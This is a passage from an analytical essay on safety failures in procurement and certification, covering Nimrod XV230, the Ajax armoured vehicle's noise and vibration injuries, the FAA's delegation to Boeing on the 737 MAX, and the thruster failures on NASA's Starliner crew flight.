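Having the MOD write the safety case itself would not have been enough to save XV230. Haddon-Cave's review shows that the MOD's own team carried out the third phase and rated hazard H73 "tolerable", although his 2017 speech described the Nimrod case as entirely outsourced. BAE had left this fire hazard unassessed, and the MOD team then assessed it badly. The team needed time, engineering knowledge and some contact with the crews at Kinloss, and a rule about who writes the safety case would not have provided them.

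Later evidence suggests that the old habits persisted. The Military Aviation Authority commissioned research on safety cases from Niteworks, a partnership between the MOD, industry and universities, which reported in October 2016. By then the authority had found in its own audits that people still poorly understood the purpose of a safety case, especially when buying a new aircraft. Many safety cases collected evidence without an argument to connect it, and procurement teams often led the work and focused on equipment. The authority rewrote its regulation and guidance in response.

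The review also reached regulators outside defence. The nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. Within the MOD, senior officials still ask staff to read the review. Stephen Wilcock, a director of engineering, did so in Defence Equipment & Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, which marked the twentieth anniversary of the loss in September 2026. He acknowledged that his organisation faced "significant resource challenges" and warned colleagues not to let them distract from safety.

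## Acting on warnings before accepting the system: the Ajax vehicle

Officials on the British Army's Ajax programme carried on despite hearing repeated warnings, a different failing from that of the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it closely. Between December 2019 and September 2020, soldiers, government scientists, a safety regulator and medical staff all raised concerns that the vehicle might be harming its crews. Trials and training continued until November 2020, with a break for the pandemic.

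Ajax is a family of six types of tracked armoured vehicle, including a reconnaissance version with a 40 mm cannon and a troop carrier called Ares. In 2014 the MOD ordered 589 vehicles from General Dynamics Land Systems UK at a firm price of £5.5 billion, according to Defense News' *Britain's Ajax program involved 'systemic and institutional' failures* (2023). The ministry planned to have the first usable group by July 2020. It missed that date and a second in June 2021, and by March 2022 it had no new date and no solution to the vehicles' noise and vibration, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022).

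### Three parts and their signatures

Most of what is known about the early warnings comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). An internal team led by the ministry's director of health and safety carried out the review in just over three weeks. The team was not looking for individuals to blame and did not analyse the contract. It described a safety case in three parts.

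| Part | What it covers | Who signed it | Who used vehicles under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The safety requirements | The review names no signatory | Nobody |
| 2 | Whether the design is safe | General Dynamics and DE&S, the procurement body | The Army's trials unit |
| 3 | Whether the vehicle is safe to operate | DE&S for the design and the Army for its operation | The Household Cavalry Regiment |

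General Dynamics had not yet formally transferred the trial vehicles to the MOD, so the Army did not sign Part 2. The soldiers who drove the least proven vehicles therefore relied on a safety case that nobody in the Army had signed. DE&S also issued a safety advice letter that set the conditions for each trial activity. The commanding officer of the trials unit was the delivery duty holder, and was therefore responsible for the soldiers' safety while relying on documents from two other organisations.

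The Army had signed Part 3, but DE&S's assurance about the design still depended on the evidence General Dynamics had supplied for Part 2. If the company's noise figures were too low, the mistake could pass through both parts despite the names of three organisations on them.

### The noise and vibration calculator

The contract required the vehicle to comply with two sets of 2005 workplace regulations, one on noise and one on vibration. These limit workers' exposure but do not specify how loud an armoured vehicle may be at a given speed, and the MOD had no standard of its own that did. General Dynamics issued internal safety notices about external noise in 2014 and internal noise in 2016, stating in both that existing controls were adequate.

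In December 2018, after crews in General Dynamics' trials reported motion sickness, DE&S issued the MOD's first formal notice of high vibration on early vehicles. DE&S told users to limit their time on board using the company's calculator, which gave the longest safe exposure for conditions such as speed and terrain. It renewed the advice in April 2019. In both notices, DE&S identified a design change as the long-term solution, but the review team saw no evidence that anyone fitted an engineering solution while soldiers were at risk.

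The calculator used a fairly small set of data, most of it from General Dynamics, and left out some sources of noise and vibration, including the crew's headset. In October 2019 crews preparing for trials changed from the company's Bluetooth headsets to the Army's model, the Combat Mk II. Part 2 of the safety case relied on the headset to block enough noise, but the Combat Mk II does not count as protective equipment. The contract made General Dynamics responsible for fitting the headset into the vehicle's communications system. A separate part of the ministry supplied the headset, and that part and DE&S were confused about which of them should check the company's work.

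On each of the first three days of the rehearsals, whole-body vibration exceeded the legal limit. The trials unit asked for instruments on every vehicle and a rapid engineering fix. In December 2019 the unit warned in a message that the Army would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration". General Dynamics agreed that month that the vehicles needed instruments, but the review team found no evidence that it installed any.

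Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the MOD's research body, told DE&S in January 2020 that the calculator's figures might be too low. In February the commanding officer of the trials unit advised against starting the trials. The officer wrote that relying on General Dynamics' unverified data and calculator was "unethical" and expressed no confidence in the company's record of providing safety information. DE&S still issued the advice letter. After consultation, the trials unit accepted the arrangement on the basis that crews could stop if they felt symptoms. The trials began on 9 March.

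That safeguard gave crews some protection against vibration, which they can feel, but little against noise, which can damage hearing without the person noticing at the time.

### How a small error in decibels becomes a large one in hours

The noise regulations set a daily limit of 87 dB(A) at the ear, averaged over eight hours. (The "A" means that the measurement gives more weight to frequencies the ear hears well.) Decibels are logarithmic. Ten more decibels means ten times as much sound energy, so a person reaches the same daily dose in a tenth of the time. If *L* is a steady level at the ear, the time to reach the limit is:

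8 hours × 10^((87 − *L*)/10)

The Ministry of Defence reported maximum noise levels on Ajax of around 117 dB(A), 30 decibels above the limit. The table shows how long a person could stay in a steady 117 dB(A) with different amounts of hearing protection.

| Reduction from hearing protection | Level at the ear | Time to reach the daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 dB(A) | 29 seconds |
| 19 dB | 98 dB(A) | 38 minutes |
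| 25 dB | 92 dB(A) | 2.5 hours |
| 30 dB | 87 dB(A) | 8 hours |

If a calculator assumes that the headset removes 25 decibels when it really removes 19, and allows a crew 2.5 hours, the crew receives four times the permitted noise dose in that time. Smaller errors also compound, because every 3 decibels doubles the dose. If the vehicle is 3 decibels louder than predicted, the headset blocks 3 decibels less than expected and the intercom adds another 3 at the ear, the crew receives eight times the planned dose.

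These times only illustrate how errors grow, and the two headset figures are invented. The figure of 117 was a maximum, and a vehicle is quieter when it slows down or idles, so real crews would have taken longer to reach the limit.

Vibration behaves similarly, though less steeply. The permitted time on board falls with the square of the vibration's strength, so a calculator that showed half the true vibration would allow four times the permitted exposure. The Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine later measured the Ares version and concluded that, in the worst case, a crew might exceed the whole-body limit in about an hour.

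### A regulator withdraws its report

The Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry of Defence's internal regulator, began a review of Ajax documents in March 2020. On 4 May it issued a report, "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX", but withdrew it three days later because of doubts about the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation. The ministry's chronology of 2020 does not mention a corrected version.

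The doubts may have been justified, since the authority had worked only from documents. But better evidence required measurements inside the vehicles, which the trials unit had been requesting since the previous winter. The authority could have issued a short demand for those measurements instead of its report.

Trials restarted on 22 June. On 9 and 10 July five soldiers went to the medical centre at Bovington, the trials unit's base, with possible symptoms of vibration injury, and DE&S limited the hours a person could spend in a moving vehicle. On 14 August three more soldiers reported possible hearing loss. That month DE&S and the Army signed Part 3, which allowed the Household Cavalry to begin training in September.

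By then the naval institute was measuring an Ares in tests commissioned by DE&S, which would have been unnecessary if General Dynamics' instruments had not been missing. Its first findings, on 10 September, were inconclusive but suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, which nobody did. On 18 September the government scientists reported that an error in the calculator had exposed crews to much more noise than people had thought. Six days later the Army postponed the next series of reliability trials at the trials unit's request, but the cavalry continued to train until 6 November. DE&S banned the use of the vehicles with engines running only after a comparison of several vehicles that week found the noise on a production model as well as on earlier ones.

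Trials resumed in February 2021 under tighter controls. By June more soldiers had symptoms, and on 25 June the MOD stopped all driving under its control.

### Why the warnings did not stop the trials

The officials who let the trials continue had some reasonable arguments. Armies test vehicles because they expect to find faults, and nobody can confirm that a design is safe for crews without eventually putting a crew inside it. The evidence also conflicted, because General Dynamics' crews said firmly that they had not experienced the problems. And the commanding officer who objected in February had accepted the controls by March.

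The Army could still have checked the unverified calculator by running short trips with instruments on the vehicle and the crew, and comparing the readings with the predictions before allowing longer trips. Instead, DE&S and the Army responded to each warning by asking for more data while soldiers continued to drive. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the events together justified a halt, though perhaps no single one did.

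A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether officials add warnings together. Suppose they begin with a 20% belief that a vehicle is harming its crews, and each warning is twice as likely if the vehicle is harming them as if it is not. One warning raises the probability to 33%, and five independent warnings raise it to 89%, but officials who consider each warning in isolation never get past 33%. The Ajax warnings were not fully independent, since the scientists and the trials commander doubted the same calculator, so five of them would raise the probability by less. The contractor's crews also provided some evidence against harm. If their reports halved the odds, 89% would become 80%. A pause to fit instruments would be sensible at a probability much lower than 80%.

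Keeping count was difficult because the incidents were spread over several records.

| Record | Period | Noise and vibration entries |
|---|---|---|
| Trials unit's spreadsheet | June 2020 to June 2021 | 75 events with symptoms or potential injury |
| General Dynamics' reporting system | December 2018 to May 2021 | 23 from the trials unit, none from the company's crews |
| Army's incident cell | To November 2020 | 12 incidents involving 9 people |
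| Minutes of the joint safety panel | December 2019 to March 2020 | No potential injuries from noise or vibration |

The numbers cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. The last row is still striking, because the panel's minutes for those months do record minor cuts, trapped fingers and twisted ankles. The panel, which included General Dynamics, the Army and DE&S, discussed whether the calculator was valid, but its list of accidents contained only visible injuries.

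The route a warning took also mattered. The commanding officer of the trials unit could reach the Army's director of capability through the ordinary chain of command, which ran through another officer, or through the duty-holder chain, which exists for risks to life. The second route went straight to the director, who was the operating duty holder. The objection of February 2020 went up the chain of command, and nobody formally raised it through the duty-holder chain. The director told the review team that he first learned of the noise and vibration problems in September 2020. In June 2021 the unit did use the duty-holder chain, and the MOD stopped the vehicles nine days later. By then there were also new symptoms to report, so the route was probably only part of the reason.

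DE&S weighed the scientists' doubts against what General Dynamics told it, then gave the Army advice that did not accurately reflect the scientists' opinion. An Army officer reading that advice could not have known how strongly the government's own experts disagreed with it. The review recommended that DE&S record who considered expert advice, how they considered it and what they did as a result. If DE&S had also sent the scientists' letter to the duty holder, the Army could have judged their concerns for itself.

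*Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a government which runs down its own expertise has to rely on companies' claims. The Army closed its working group on noise and vibration in 2018, the year of the first formal notice, and programme staff did not understand the subject well enough. Lost expertise explains only part of what happened, because the government's scientists found the weakness in the calculator before the trials began, and the Army had a capable noise-measurement team that the programme did not consult. The ministry had enough knowledge to be an intelligent customer, but the people who held it could not stop the work.

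### Production before the end of testing

The 2014 contract had also made a pause expensive. The ministry agreed to let General Dynamics start manufacturing before it had finished demonstrating the design, in return for £600 million of efficiency savings and a further £125 million discount. Testing then fell behind, but the production schedule did not change. In 2017 the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority warned that the overlap could lead to refits and repeated tests.

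Because of the overlap, a regiment was learning to use production vehicles while the trials unit was still finding faults in them, which exposed more people to those faults. The overlap also removed the clear point at which an official would normally review the test results and decide whether to buy. By the time the warnings arrived, the company was already building the vehicles, and an official who took the warnings seriously had to question a purchase the ministry had made years earlier. The paper supporting the 2014 decision had sections on affordability, schedule and military capability, but it gave no details on safety.

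By 9 December 2021 the Ministry of Defence had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health, and 17 were still under specialist care. Eleven had a recommendation for long-term limits on noise exposure, although seven of them had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. Four people had been discharged, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The other 40 had declined an assessment or not yet attended one, so the full extent of the harm was unknown. The ministry could not establish that Ajax had caused the hearing loss but thought it might have contributed.

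### No certificate for land vehicles

The 2021 review found that new land equipment, unlike military aircraft and ships, does not need independent certification from the Defence Safety Authority. The authority's land regulator requires a project to have a safety case but takes no part in approving it. For Ajax, General Dynamics produced the evidence of compliance, DE&S verified it, and nobody outside the programme had to approve the vehicle's safety before soldiers used it.

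A regulator that issues certificates can wait until the programme produces convincing evidence. The land regulator had no certificate to withhold, so the authority had to make its own case against the vehicle. The case it made in its May 2020 report was too weak, and the report was withdrawn within three days. Certification would have put the burden of proof on the people who had access to the vehicles and the money to measure them.

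A certificate would have protected the crews only if the certifier had insisted on measurements at the ear, with the Army's headset and the intercom in use. An outside body that only read General Dynamics' calculations could have accepted them, as DE&S did. The review recommended that the ministry choose between certification and a specific regulation for new land equipment, and that it fund the land regulator to meet the standard set by the Military Aviation Authority.

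### The Sheldon review

Defence Secretary Ben Wallace commissioned a second inquiry in May 2022. Its terms of reference, quoted in the Ministry of Defence's *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, concentrated on how the ministry "shares and elevates issues". Clive Sheldon, a barrister, led the inquiry and set out his findings in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023). He was not asked what caused the noise, or whether the ministry or General Dynamics was to blame for it.

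Defense News reported that Sheldon found errors of judgement and "optimism bias" among some senior people, but described the failures as systemic and institutional. DE&S, the procurement body, was at odds with the government scientists and disagreed with General Dynamics about many issues. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told Parliament that people had been reluctant to raise real problems and that their seniors had sometimes been reluctant to listen. According to Forces News, he added that Sheldon had seen no evidence of misconduct and had not found that anyone misled ministers or Parliament.

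Sheldon made 24 recommendations, including that the officials in charge of major programmes stay in post for at least five years. The government accepted 15 outright and nine in principle. On the day the ministry published the report, it announced that the Household Cavalry had begun field training with Ajax.

### The readiness declaration of November 2025

Initial operating capability is the point at which a first squadron can deploy on operations. The programme met all the criteria for it on 23 July 2025, and the Army declared it on 15 September, according to *General Dynamics*, a parliamentary answer by Luke Pollard (2026), the minister for defence readiness and industry. Pollard announced it publicly on 5 November.

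Pollard had reason to be cautious. He told Parliament that he had asked for and received written assurances from senior personnel that the system was safe (Pollard, 2025). They told him that Ajax was "demonstrably safe", according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, adds that on the day before the announcement Pollard sought reassurance from the senior responsible owner, the commander of the Field Army, the head of the Army and his deputy, and the National Armaments Director.

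Just over a week later the Army took the vehicles to Salisbury Plain for Exercise Titan Storm. On 22 November, after eight days, it stopped the exercise because soldiers had symptoms associated with noise and vibration. Pollard first put the number of soldiers affected at around 30. Felstead and an MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Ajax Initial Operating Capacity* give 33, while UK Defence Journal and Markson (2026), in *'Angry is an understatement'*, give 35. Pollard suspended training with Ajax, and in December he also halted trials.

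A ministerial review then examined the advice Pollard had received. In January 2026 he said that briefings to ministers had not reflected the full breadth of the safety risks. According to Markson, the review found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level". The senior responsible owner lost the post, and Pollard withdrew the declaration of readiness, although he later told MPs that he had "paused" it.

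Five answers protected Pollard little more than one would have, because all five people relied on what others reported to them. A minister in that position would learn more from the trials unit's latest readings and a list of unresolved objections that showed who had raised each one.

### What the Simcock review found

Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, examined the events leading up to the declaration. The government published his report, *The Second Armoured Cavalry Programme Lessons Learnt Review*, on 30 November 2026. He concluded that the quality of Ajax was well short of what operations would have required when the ministry declared it ready. Problems with the design and the build had made the vehicles unreliable and hard to operate and maintain.

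He criticised the organisation as strongly as the vehicle. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes him as calling the safety culture "outdated and immature" and saying that leaders often disregarded staff concerns. Some soldiers who tested Ajax felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*.

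Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers. He pointed instead to optimism bias, poor communication, and failures of listening and assurance. A ministry can punish people who lie to it, but it is much harder to deal with a series of honest people who each make a concern sound slightly less serious before passing it on.

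Felstead quotes Simcock as saying that many of the faults Sheldon described were still present after a complete change of leadership. Simcock took this as a sign that the causes lay in the culture and the system. By then, the ministry's 2021 review and Sheldon's had together produced more than 40 recommendations. Simcock added none and presented Ajax as a "cautionary tale" for other programmes. This spares the ministry another list of recommendations, but it also leaves Parliament with nothing specific to check.

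Pollard accepted the findings. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, admitted that "we did not listen well enough". The government is keeping the vehicle, which Pollard considers essential to how the Army will fight in future, and is adding £2.2 billion to the budget. Most of this pays for support that Pollard said the ministry had always planned. The total cost is now more than £8 billion.

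### Safe if soldiers maintain and operate it correctly

The ministry's current position on safety is based on two technical investigations in 2026. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's own safety investigators had found no single cause for the soldiers' symptoms and blamed a combination of factors. In July, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), a panel of 51 outside experts agreed with the investigators that Ajax is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it "within the correct parameters". The panel also made 41 recommendations, on subjects including maintenance, training, motion sickness and vibration.

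The investigators' claim may be true, but it applies only when the vehicle is kept within its parameters. An accountable official also needs to know how often soldiers in the field will meet that condition. Simcock's finding that the vehicles were hard to operate and maintain is a reason to doubt that soldiers met it reliably in 2025. If a tired crew on exercise cannot keep the vehicle within its parameters, the injuries that follow are a foreseeable result of the design as well as the maintenance.

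The 2021 review, for example, listed track tension among the sources of noise and vibration, and the new budget includes money for an automatic track tensioner, subject to successful trials. The device would make the crew's safety depend less on how carefully someone had adjusted the track. It would also be the kind of engineering change that DE&S called for in its first notice in December 2018.

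The MOD has resumed accepting vehicles from General Dynamics, and limited training has restarted. The company reports to Pollard's office every 30 days on its work to improve quality, and Pollard says the Army's next steps will depend on evidence rather than a timetable. The most useful evidence would come from ordinary crews using and maintaining the vehicles in the field for several weeks, with instruments recording the crews' exposure to noise and vibration. The ministry should decide before those trials which readings would make it stop.

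## Relying on the contractor's own approvals: the 737 MAX and Starliner

British officials relied on the contractor's figures for Ajax but signed the safety documents themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it lets selected employees of manufacturers such as Boeing decide on its behalf whether parts of their company's aircraft meet FAA rules. Boeing employees did this for much of the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

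The FAA judges airliner designs against published rules rather than a contract, and airlines choose and pay the supplier. But like a defence ministry, the FAA answers to the public for a design that the manufacturer understands far better than any official does. NASA, as a buyer, had the same problem when it paid Boeing to carry astronauts in the Starliner spacecraft.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

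The FAA has delegated some of its work to industry for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under the current scheme, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who check designs and make findings on the FAA's behalf. During the MAX programme these employees were called authorised representatives, and they remained on Boeing's payroll.

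The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA delegates because its staff is limited, the manufacturer's engineers know the product, and aircraft have become more complex. Delegation also saves time, since a company does not have to wait for a government engineer to get to each document.

After the crashes, the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join it in reviewing how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, about one for every 60 people in Boeing's unit, and some of them may have been new to the work.

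The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and to handle anything new or safety-critical itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives had technical knowledge that many independent assessors lack, but no organisational or financial independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the scheme did not ensure enough independence. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that the scheme did not prevent representatives from having conflicting duties.

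### How MCAS gained more power

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Without a correction, it might not have met the FAA's handling rules in tight turns at high speed, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without any command from the pilot.

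Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act in those conditions too. A control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so the redesign raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight. An authorised representative asked about this in December 2015. After a test flight in June 2016, someone again asked about faulty sensor data, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. An engineer also asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added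 that a pilot countering the software could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told the House committee's staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing's own people had therefore asked the right questions more than two years before the first crash. The House committee found that the representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not pass them to the FAA. No rule required the representative to do so, and Boeing's procedures discouraged it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, representatives with a question had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts.

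### What the FAA was told

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, and described it as new in some documents. But in June 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

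Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required pilots of earlier 737s to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

On 30 March 2016, hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that the software had become more powerful. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

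An FAA engineer would also have struggled to learn about the change from the certification documents. Boeing had revised many of them from the previous 737's, which left the description of MCAS scattered. The certification plans did not describe its new role at low speed. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers.

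The FAA originally kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because the analysis needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March.

The inspector general found that the FAA relied on Boeing to point out significant changes and that Boeing had not flagged MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing's description of the software therefore affected how closely the FAA examined it, much as a contractor's risk estimate under MIL-STD-882E affects which official has to sign.

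### Four seconds to respond

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a faulty activation, and assumed they would recognise the problem in one second and respond correctly within another three. These times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The joint review found no studies that supported the guidance, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer.

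The delay matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected a pilot to cope with that. MCAS took just over nine seconds to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face all of that movement. If the sensor was still giving a false reading after the pilot corrected the trim, MCAS could activate again.

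In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot was slow to respond in a simulator, taking more than ten seconds, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, airlines or their pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

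The simulator run showed what would happen if an airline crew reacted slowly, though a single run could not show how often crews would. Boeing could have tested ordinary crews, with the alarms that a failed sensor would set off, before relying on a four-second response.

The calculation of risk had another weakness. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. According to the joint review, the analysis took credit for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions. A much less reliable system could therefore meet the target:

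1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The joint review called this a non-standard use of the FAA's guidance, which gives the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing test flights. The factor offered little protection against a bad sensor, which could trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the cut-out switches.

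The next day another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

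Boeing had made the crew's response its main protection against a failed sensor, so it needed good evidence of how crews would respond. Some people blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and a mechanic offered photographs as proof of the sensor repair, which investigators rejected because they showed a different aircraft. Both Lion Air pilots, however, had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours.

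### How far delegation was to blame

The joint review team thought a regulator could safely delegate a great deal if it stayed closely involved, which the FAA had not done with MCAS. The team believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The safety record also weakens the general case for ending delegation. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, even though manufacturers were doing most of the certification work on many programmes. However, many of the aircraft in service had been approved under earlier arrangements, and the House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

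The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, is the harshest of the three official accounts and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture". The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process therefore allowed a dangerous design through even when followed. All three accounts agree that the FAA did not properly understand MCAS.

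The sources agree less about pressure on the representatives. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the evidence of undue pressure in an earlier inspector general's report did not relate directly to the MAX, whereas the joint review found signs of such pressure on the MAX programme.

Giving government engineers more of the work would not have been enough if their managers ignored them. The House committee describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

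### What the FAA took back

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour for an airliner's critical features before it delegates a finding that the design complies. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the people a company appoints to act on the agency's behalf. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the Act allows larger penalties for putting undue pressure on these people. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure.

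HSToday reports that the FAA itself made the compliance findings on the MAX's design changes when it approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors. Although the government had taken back the decision, Boeing could still affect the evidence behind it. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

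The FAA also took over issuing the certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery, which Boeing had been allowed to issue itself. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the two alternating weeks.

This second kind of delegation would not have exposed the danger of MCAS, because the certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design, which included MCAS. It was relevant to another fault, in the warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The approved design included this warning, but it did not work on about 200 MAXs that Boeing had delivered. An authorised representative had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

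In 2021 the inspector general made 14 recommendations, two of which were still open in June 2026. One is to update the rule for approving new versions of old aircraft. The other concerns the FAA group that assesses how pilots will operate and train for an aircraft. Both address weaknesses that contributed to the inadequate scrutiny of MCAS.

### Starliner: a flight service with a private design

NASA traditionally owned its crewed spacecraft and controlled their design. To replace the shuttle on flights to the International Space Station, it decided to buy a service instead. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. NASA set the safety and performance requirements, while each company designed, owned and operated its spacecraft.

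NASA calls its access to the companies' work "insight". Its engineers could attend reviews, examine data and question tests, but they did not direct the design as they had on the shuttle. NASA still had to certify each spacecraft and agree to each launch with its astronauts aboard, but without much of the control that had once informed those decisions about risk.

Starliner's fixed-price contract protects the taxpayer from overruns, and Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the program. But a fixed price also gives the company a reason to resist tests the contract doesn't require, and an official who demands one may have to find the money for it. The people who knew Starliner's thrusters best worked for a subcontractor, Aerojet Rocketdyne, so Boeing stood between them and NASA.

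### The crewed test of 2024

Starliner took off with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. NASA and Boeing knew about a small helium leak and had decided it was safe to fly with. More leaks appeared in orbit. As the spacecraft approached the station, five of the 28 small thrusters that steer it failed, and it temporarily lost some ability to manoeuvre. Controllers recovered four of them, and the spacecraft docked.

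Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022. In the summer of 2024, NASA and Boeing fired a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat could make a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. They could not be sure how the thrusters would behave on the return flight.

Boeing argued that its tests showed Starliner could bring the crew back safely. Many NASA engineers were not convinced, and on 24 August the agency decided to return the spacecraft without its crew. It landed safely in September. The flight was planned for eight to 14 days but lasted 93 days, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025, after nine months in orbit.

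The safe landing is weak evidence that Boeing was right. A spacecraft with a 1 in 20 chance of killing its crew would land safely 95% of the time. NASA required that risk to be no more than 1 in 270 for a whole mission.

NASA made its June and August decisions under the same contract. By August it had data from the flight and the ground tests, and its own engineers had studied the thrusters closely. It also had another way to bring the crew home, which makes it much easier for an official to refuse a contractor.

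### What NASA's investigation found

NASA set up an independent team in February 2025 to examine the technical, organisational and cultural causes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. The agency published the report a year later. ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026) summarises the team's findings as a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. Qualification is the testing that shows a part will work in the conditions it will face in use, which for a thruster include heat from neighbouring parts as well as its own.

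NASA also classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control and the cost. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that the losses of Challenger and Columbia are in the same category. The comparison can mislead because nobody died on Starliner, but the failure was dangerous, and NASA had waited 20 months to classify it correctly.

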